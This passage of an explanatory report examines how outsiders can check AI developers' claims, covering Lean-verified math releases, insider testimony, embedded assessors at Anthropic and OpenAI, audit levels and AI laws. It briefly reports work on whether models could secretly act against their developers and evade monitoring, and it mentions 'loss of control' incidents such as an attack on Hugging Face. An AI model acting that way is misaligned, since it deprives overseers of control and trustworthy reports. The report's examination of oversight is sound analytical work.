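To address how much humans directed the work, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* cites transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA and recognizes the unusual repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and their four co-authors all work at Anthropic. Transcripts are good evidence of what the model did after it received its instructions, but weaker evidence of how much expertise went into those instructions. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six are senior molecular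 biologists, and said such systems do well at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

OpenAI has faced a more serious complaint of the same kind. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas in its solution to a famous problem about the motion of fluids. OpenAI denied this. In both disputes, the developer holds most of the records that could settle the matter.

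### Proofs that anyone can check

Outsiders can check some evidence themselves, so it hardly matters that it comes from the developer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. Most of the content came from a model that the public can't use. About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, the proof-checking language that Anthropic used for part of FlashProve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

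Anyone can download Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step of a proof, and run it on OpenAI's files. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement at the top of the file follows from Lean's basic assumptions, no matter who wrote the proof or why. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, explains that this lets readers of a smaller OpenAI release in August trust the kernel instead of the model. A person still has to check whether the formal statement matches the claim.

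That step can go wrong in small ways. Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has published an accepted proof that there are infinitely many. A correct formal statement would be:

**For every number N, there is a prime p such that p > N *and* p + 2 is prime.**

Suppose someone types "or" instead of "and". Then *p* = 3 works for every *N*, because 5 is prime. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof, but the statement would no longer have anything to do with the famous question.

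Real statements are much longer and may rely on dozens of definitions, any of which could contain a slip like this. Lean also has conventions that surprise newcomers, such as evaluating 2 − 3 as 0 when working with natural numbers, which can't be negative. The reader should also use Lean to list the assumptions behind the proof, because an author can add an unproved one or leave a placeholder for a missing step.

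Ideally, a specialist with no connection to the developer would read the formal statement. OpenAI said in its August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that its staff had helped write the Lean proofs and that it took responsibility for their correctness. An error in the formal statement would therefore be OpenAI's own, and authors are bad at spotting their own mistakes.

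Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not how OpenAI produced it. The company said that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Lean would accept the same file if the work had taken a month, or if a mathematician had supplied the main idea. OpenAI released summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

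### What reviewers have found in the 722 manuscripts

More than half of the main results had no Lean proof when Infobae reported on them in late November, so specialists have to check those by reading them. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof could be wrong.

OpenAI withdrew three of its math papers on 7 October, the day after releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* report this, both relying on Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, statements and citations.

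Accounts differ on who found the wrong sign. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. OpenAI and the experts may have found it independently. If only OpenAI found it, outsiders have caught fewer errors than it seems, and the fact that they haven't forced more withdrawals is weaker evidence that the remaining claims are correct.

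The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total. This is not an error rate, because it counts only the problems that somebody has found and OpenAI has acted on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted about the release, has not endorsed the findings.

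Some manuscripts are hard to review. In an essay for *The Conversation*, Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as rubbish, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had looked at were better at citing other people's work. An unreadable proof may still be correct, but until someone understands it or translates it into Lean, readers have to rely on OpenAI's claim that it is.

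Lee also asked ChatGPT about the results, and it called at least one of the most prominent ones a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can easily reject a correct proof it failed to follow.

Mathematicians could roughly estimate the error rate by drawing 40 of the unformalized manuscripts at random and paying two referees to read each one. If the referees found no serious errors, the true rate would probably be below about 7 per cent. OpenAI should not choose the 40, for the reasons in the previous section.

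Neither a Lean proof nor a referee's report can show how often the model failed. OpenAI said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The 372 groups of results amount to about 9 per cent of 4,000, which isn't a success rate because one group may answer several problems, OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results, and some of the published proofs may be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, so that mathematicians could see whether those problems have something in common, such as requiring a new concept.

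Even an unverified total improves on the August release. When OpenAI announced ten solved problems that month, Willison (2026) noted that there was no news of how many others it had spent money on without solving them.

Outsiders can know how many problems a developer's model was given if they set the problems themselves. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set ten problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts. Readers knew how many problems there were, so OpenAI could not drop the hardest unnoticed. It could still have run the model many times on each problem and shown only the best attempt.

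### Testimony from current and former staff

A developer's current and former staff can describe tests and arguments that no outsider has seen. Their testimony is most useful for establishing that such evidence exists. Suppose a former engineer says that the company ran a test that its system card doesn't mention, though she never saw the result. If she is believable, a reader might raise their estimate of the probability that the company has a result from 50 to 99 per cent. In Dye's model from the previous section, the probability that the silent company is concealing a result then rises from 29 to 90 per cent.

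She is a weaker witness on how safe the model is overall. She may have worked on only one part of it, left before the final checkpoint, or heard about the worst incidents but not the routine successes.

A dispute over computing power at OpenAI shows how much outsiders can learn from testimony. In July 2023 the company promised a new safety research team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever and so was in an excellent position to know, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

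Readers can't tell whether these are seven independent witnesses, because Leike may have been one of the unnamed people, or the others may have heard the claim from him. They do know that OpenAI made the promise, because the company published it. OpenAI's allocation records would show whether it kept the promise, and are among the records that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see.

Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. That gave him a possible motive for criticizing OpenAI, though he may equally have moved because of the problems he described. Other former staff may have a grievance or a cause to promote. Current staff usually have motives to defend the company, since many own shares and all need their managers' goodwill. Everyone with inside knowledge has some interest, so rejecting witnesses for having one would leave nobody to ask. It is more useful to consider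 whether the motive could explain the particular statement. A resentful employee might well exaggerate how careless her managers were, but inventing a dated memo would be risky because the company could show that it never existed.

Speaking out can also cost former employees money. In May 2024, *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but not that his forecasts about AI are accurate. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

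Agreements like this also make the silence of former staff hard to interpret. If fifty people leave a company and none complains, they may have been content or may have signed such an agreement. Current staff also risk dismissal if they complain (the next section covers dismissals at OpenAI).

Outsiders can be too dismissive of insiders. thezvi notes that people inside AI companies had been warning loudly about the speed of progress for some time before METR estimated, in its November assessment, that the pace had roughly doubled. Many people were still surprised, including METR's own team, which had not expected a large acceleration. The assessment supports what the insiders had been saying, but it isn't fully independent of them because METR used Anthropic's internal evidence.

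A reporter or regulator who wants to corroborate testimony can begin by separating what the witness saw from what she heard. "I read the results in March" is much stronger evidence than "everyone knew the results were bad". The interviewer can then ask for details that someone else could confirm, such as the name of a document, the date of a meeting or who was there, and interview the other people separately without telling them what the first witness said. If three employees all mention the same failed test, their agreement is stronger evidence if each of them worked on it than if all three read about it in one message on the company's chat system.

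Small details can help even if they are unrelated to safety. If the witness says the test ran late because of a power cut, and the electricity company's records show a power cut that day, she was probably there. The records don't confirm what she says about the result, but the reporter can now ask the developer about a particular test on a particular date. That question is much harder to answer vaguely than whether the developer's models are safe.

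## Giving outside assessors access, by agreement or by law

An external assessor working inside an AI company may be able to check the developer's account of a particular test against the log, whereas a reporter can only print what the developer says. How much more the assessor can verify depends on the terms the two sides agree before the work starts, and those terms varied a great deal in 2026.

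### The terms that decide what an assessment is worth

A reader who wants to know how far to rely on an assessment should look for the answers to these questions:

- Who chose the assessor, and who paid?
- What could the assessor see, and what was off limits?
- Could staff speak to the assessor privately?
- Could the company block publication, or only remove passages?
- Could the assessor tell readers that the company had removed something?

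Most of the damage from a company's power to block publication occurs before anyone uses it. If an assessor reaches a favorable conclusion for 90 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of dangerous ones, a favorable report has a likelihood ratio of 3. That ratio stays the same if the company blocks every unfavorable report. Readers who knew that an assessment was under way can also learn from a missing report, since no report would appear for 10 per cent of safe models and 70 per cent of dangerous ones. If no report appears, a reader who started at even odds should be only about 13 per cent confident that the model is safe.

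But an assessor who needs permission to publish has a reason to soften the report until the company will accept it. If assessors soften half of their unfavorable reports into favorable ones, 95 per cent of safe models and 65 per cent of dangerous ones get a favorable report, and the ratio between those rates falls to about 1.5. Announcing an assessment in advance helps readers notice a missing report, but not a softened one.

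The right to disclose redactions matters for a similar reason. If an assessor can write that the company removed most of the evidence for her third conclusion, readers can discount that conclusion and keep the rest. Otherwise, they have to treat the whole report as possibly incomplete.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company and rely less on its own claims.

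AAL-1 corresponds to best practice in January 2026, when the paper came out. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public material, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organization. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers in general and want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

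At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 can rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

Suppose a company claims that it monitored all internal use of its models in June. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitoring program and read the company's summary of its coverage. At AAL-2 she might also sample the logs, interview the engineers and look at how the company allocated its computing power. At AAL-4 she would have to establish that no model ran unmonitored on machines missing from every record she had seen, and nobody knows how to do that reliably at a large AI company.

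Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the conditions on which a conclusion depends. The conclusion would lapse automatically if one of them changed, for example because the company had replaced the model. They call for cooling-off periods before people move between auditors and developers, and for standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper. All three organizations assess AI developers and would get more work if companies followed its advice. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, but the description of the levels is useful regardless.

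### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic sorts its assessors into three tiers. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is its only member.

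Anthropic has given six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Its employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

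Anthropic keeps some subjects from the team, including model architecture, which could well matter to an assessment of risk. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because assessors may also work for other developers. But Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The six also work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. That protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means few of the team's colleagues can check its reasoning against the evidence.

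Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience, and he expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. Bank examiners also have state authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

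### OpenAI's summer pilot and November agreements

OpenAI tried a more restrictive arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. Reuters reported that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the agreement gave the public only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose the redactions independently. The researchers said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

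The summary is therefore hard to use as evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. A reader can't tell how it differs from the longer report, or whether OpenAI cut anything from it. The longer report may still have been very useful to OpenAI's engineers.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests after training. Goodfire, which studies the calculations inside models, will help monitor and debug training.

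Some of the four agreements are more relevant to an outsider than others. Mowshowitz (2026, cited earlier as thezvi), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's assessments, and comments that this seems a lot like contract work. METR's assessment should be more informative, because METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run and can sample the relevant checkpoints. But METR can't choose to examine other runs, so it could miss a problem that occurred only in those.

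Apollo has published the most detailed terms. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic and those of the summer pilot.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Two people, for three weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk teams | Code, documentation and some staff, under escort | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
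| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Some technical staff | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before others say anything substantial |
| Publication | No company veto | A broad summary only | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions |
| May the assessor discuss redactions? | Yes, and dispute them | No | Yes, and explain how they affect the conclusions |

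In all three cases the developer chose the assessor. Apollo's terms also let OpenAI restrict access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence for that finding, so readers may have to accept the conclusion on Apollo's authority. Anthropic's arrangement with METR can lead to the same result, and did in METR's November assessment, which the next section discusses.

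Apollo will publish a list of questions it couldn't assess, which may be as useful as its findings. If a report omits the largest training run, readers will want to know whether Apollo ran out of time or OpenAI refused access.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people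 not on the approved list.

Von Arx is right that this isn't the access an employee has. Slack matters especially because staff write there to get their work done, as Jenkinson's clerks did, while an engineer in a scheduled interview knows that an assessor is taking notes. Still, access to checkpoints and training records goes well beyond what most outsiders had before. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's earlier practice, in which outside teams mostly tested early versions of a model before launch.

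### Why companies want a say in publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description wasn't accurate for all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

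The companies' main worry was that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. An assessor who spends four months at one developer learns which ideas worked and which failed, and she still knows this when she starts at the next. The measures discussed included having company staff watch assessors at work and barring an assessor embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either would make leaks less likely, but the first would prevent assessors from speaking privately with employees, and the second would leave fewer assessors available in a field that already has few qualified people.

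Another reason Anthropic gave for keeping the right to approve reports by new evaluators is that they are still learning how its models work. They may misread a log, but a company can correct factual mistakes without a veto. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the company a structured opportunity to do so while the auditor keeps control of the conclusions.

Assessors can feel pressure even when the company removes little from their report. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI, a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted,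 edited and redacted the report.

This admission is useful because readers could not have detected the influence from the text. It also suggests that other assessors may be making similar compromises without disclosing them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR has accepted restrictive terms elsewhere. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. This probably helped persuade competitors to take part in the same exercise, but it also let each company keep unflattering non-public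 facts out of the public report.

Evaluators have since tried to agree on minimum terms, so that a developer can't pick the evaluator that asks for the least. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that readers learn about any redactions or limits on access. Reuters quoted METR's promise to "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work" at Anthropic.

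### When an employee tells an assessor something

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally states that it is true (a "company attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in June. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

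A good argument for this rule is that what employees say needs independent confirmation anyway. Readers can also rely more on an attestation than on an anonymous remark, because the company can't later blame a confused engineer if the attestation is false.

But the rule is most restrictive when testimony is most needed. If the monitor had also stopped writing logs, as happened in Anthropic's eleven-month gap, the engineer's memory might be the only evidence, and OpenAI would decide whether the public could learn what she said. OpenAI could refuse because the statement was wrong, because it couldn't confirm it, or because it was true and embarrassing, and the refusal wouldn't show which.

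Asking for an attestation may also expose the source. If only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI's managers could guess who had talked. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking about several facts at once, or by looking for a document first. Staff will probably be more open if they know before the interview how Apollo would handle such a request.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees had a recent reason to be cautious. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety or alignment. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company accused them of passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organization. News reports did not establish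 what the information was or who had received it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had been warning for months that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

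The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

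OpenAI answered on 9 October that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it would not discuss individual cases further. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, which it announced the following month.

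The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers could have broken a rule about sensitive information while sincerely believing that their work with METR required it, and OpenAI could have enforced the rule more strictly against people it found troublesome. The company's investigation file would help settle this, but only OpenAI has it. The company's mention of a further breach deserves little weight while no outsider can check it. Korbak reports first-hand what he was told, but he is guessing at the company's motive.

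Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their belief reflects OpenAI's reputation and adds no evidence about the dismissals.

The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. An engineer who can't tell what her former colleagues did wrong doesn't know what she may safely tell an assessor. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a clear rule on what staff may share with assessors, without discussing the three cases.

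### Who pays

METR relies on donations rather than payment from developers. According to CNBC (2026), it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation had no settled funding system and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

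Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that refusing payment isn't enough to make an auditor independent. An auditor also has to consider whether it will lose future business if its report is unfavorable. For METR, the equivalent would be losing access to the next model.

### A randomized trial of auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to hire a private firm to audit their emissions each year. They chose and paid the firm themselves, so an auditor who reported high pollution could easily lose the client.

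The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, with these changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of doing the job properly.
3. Technicians revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements.
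4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

The other factories kept the old system. Auditors there reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

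Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the law. Some firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules had changed their incentives, so the improvement can't have come just from having more honest firms in one group.

The factories' emissions also fell by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Presumably the owners of those plants had the most to fear once the regulator could believe the audits.

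### How far the result carries over to AI

AI developers choose their own assessors, as the factories did under the old system. The trial gives strong evidence that this arrangement can corrupt reports on a large scale, even when auditors are qualified and legally required to tell the truth. It doesn't show that AI assessors are dishonest. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's arguments several times, and as a nonprofit funded by donations, it has different incentives from a small firm funded by fees from factories.

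The remedies are harder to apply to AI. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again and compare the result with the auditor's. No instrument can measure whether a model has hidden aims, so two competent and careful assessors could disagree. But a second team could repeat parts of an assessment, such as marking a random fifth of the transcripts again or rerunning a few tests on the same checkpoint, and publish how often it got the same answer.

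Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had many such auditors, but few organizations can currently assess a leading AI developer, and those few specialize in different risks. A lottery among three candidates would still be better than letting the developer choose, but the developer would have to share its secrets with an organization it might not trust. Accreditation that includes security checks could make this more acceptable to developers.

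The factories in Gujarat also faced a regulator with numerical limits and the power to close them. An honest report that a model is dangerous may change nothing if nobody has the authority to act on it. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. For instance, a central fund that pays assessors but still lets developers choose them might achieve much less than the trial did.

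### What the European Union can compel

The European Union's AI Act gives public officials the most direct access. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't establish whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk at European level, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access to the model and its source code.

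A developer that refuses access, or answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the fine could reach €1.5 billion.

These powers remove the developer's right to choose who examines its evidence. The public benefits less, because the Commission must protect trade secrets and need not publish what it sees. Outsiders will learn the result mainly if the Commission announces a decision. Developers of the most powerful models can also sign a voluntary code of practice that asks them to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

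### What American states require

The main American laws deal with what developers must publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also say to what extent third-party evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

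SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but the developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. An outsider who finds an unexplained gap in one of these documents can ask the company to comply with the law, and the state's attorney general may be able to obtain the original.

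The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This could apply to a company's published attestation about such a risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The hypothetical company in an earlier section stood to gain $50 million from a misleading safety claim, so a single fine of that size would hardly deter it, though the publicity might.

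New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Act's main duties begin on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 an outsider can't yet cite it to complain about a missing incident report. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements.

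Illinois SB 315 appears to go further than either towards requiring outside audits of large developers. Its value will depend on the terms set out at the start of this section, so readers should check the enacted text for who selects the auditor, when the first audit is due and how much of the result will be public.

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. One creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which would check whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and the other sets up a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws. A registry helps outsiders find out who an auditor is, but it doesn't itself require developers to give auditors access. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also provides for verification organizations but is not yet law.

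Courts can compel access too, though slowly. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, as the tobacco cases did. Whether the public sees them depends on the judge and the terms of any settlement.

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator but does not specify what the auditor may see or publish, so any of the arrangements in the table, including the summer pilot, could plausibly satisfy it. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its November agreements but, as Mowshowitz noticed, did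 not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access.

### Legal protection for staff who speak

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer can't punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe this. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

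California's list of recipients for protected reports does not include the assessors METR and Apollo. An engineer who reports a disabled monitor to the attorney general may therefore have clearer protection than one who tells an assessor embedded at the company, unless her employer has authorized the conversation. Yet the assessor is more likely than the attorney general to understand the problem and can look into it the same day. Developers could close this gap by promising in their contracts not to punish staff for anything they tell an embedded assessor in good faith, and assessors could refuse to start work without that promise.

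## A worked case: METR's assessment of AI research speed at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI had sped up AI research at Anthropic. This matters because if a company's models help to build their successors, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared safeguards. METR spent eleven weeks with internal records that outsiders rarely see, but it warned at the top of its report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have a competent assessor's conclusions but only part of the reasoning behind them.

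### What METR claimed

METR's main conclusion is that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a passage thezvi quotes, METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project believed the "about twice" estimate.

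A well-specified task, such as making a program run faster, has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR was unsure how far the gains extend to work that requires other skills, such as deciding which program is worth writing. "Twice as fast" is relative to Anthropic's own past speed, not to its competitors' speed or to how fast Anthropic would be without AI.

The news coverage obscured some of these limits. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* opens by claiming that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. It mentions the restriction to well-specified tasks several paragraphs later, and it makes the comparison with one year earlier instead of with a 19-month period.

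### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, without payment. They received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods, computing power and spending on AI agents, internal staff surveys, counts of code written, and documents about research that models had done on their own. They also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff, within a wide but predefined scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information it considered too sensitive.

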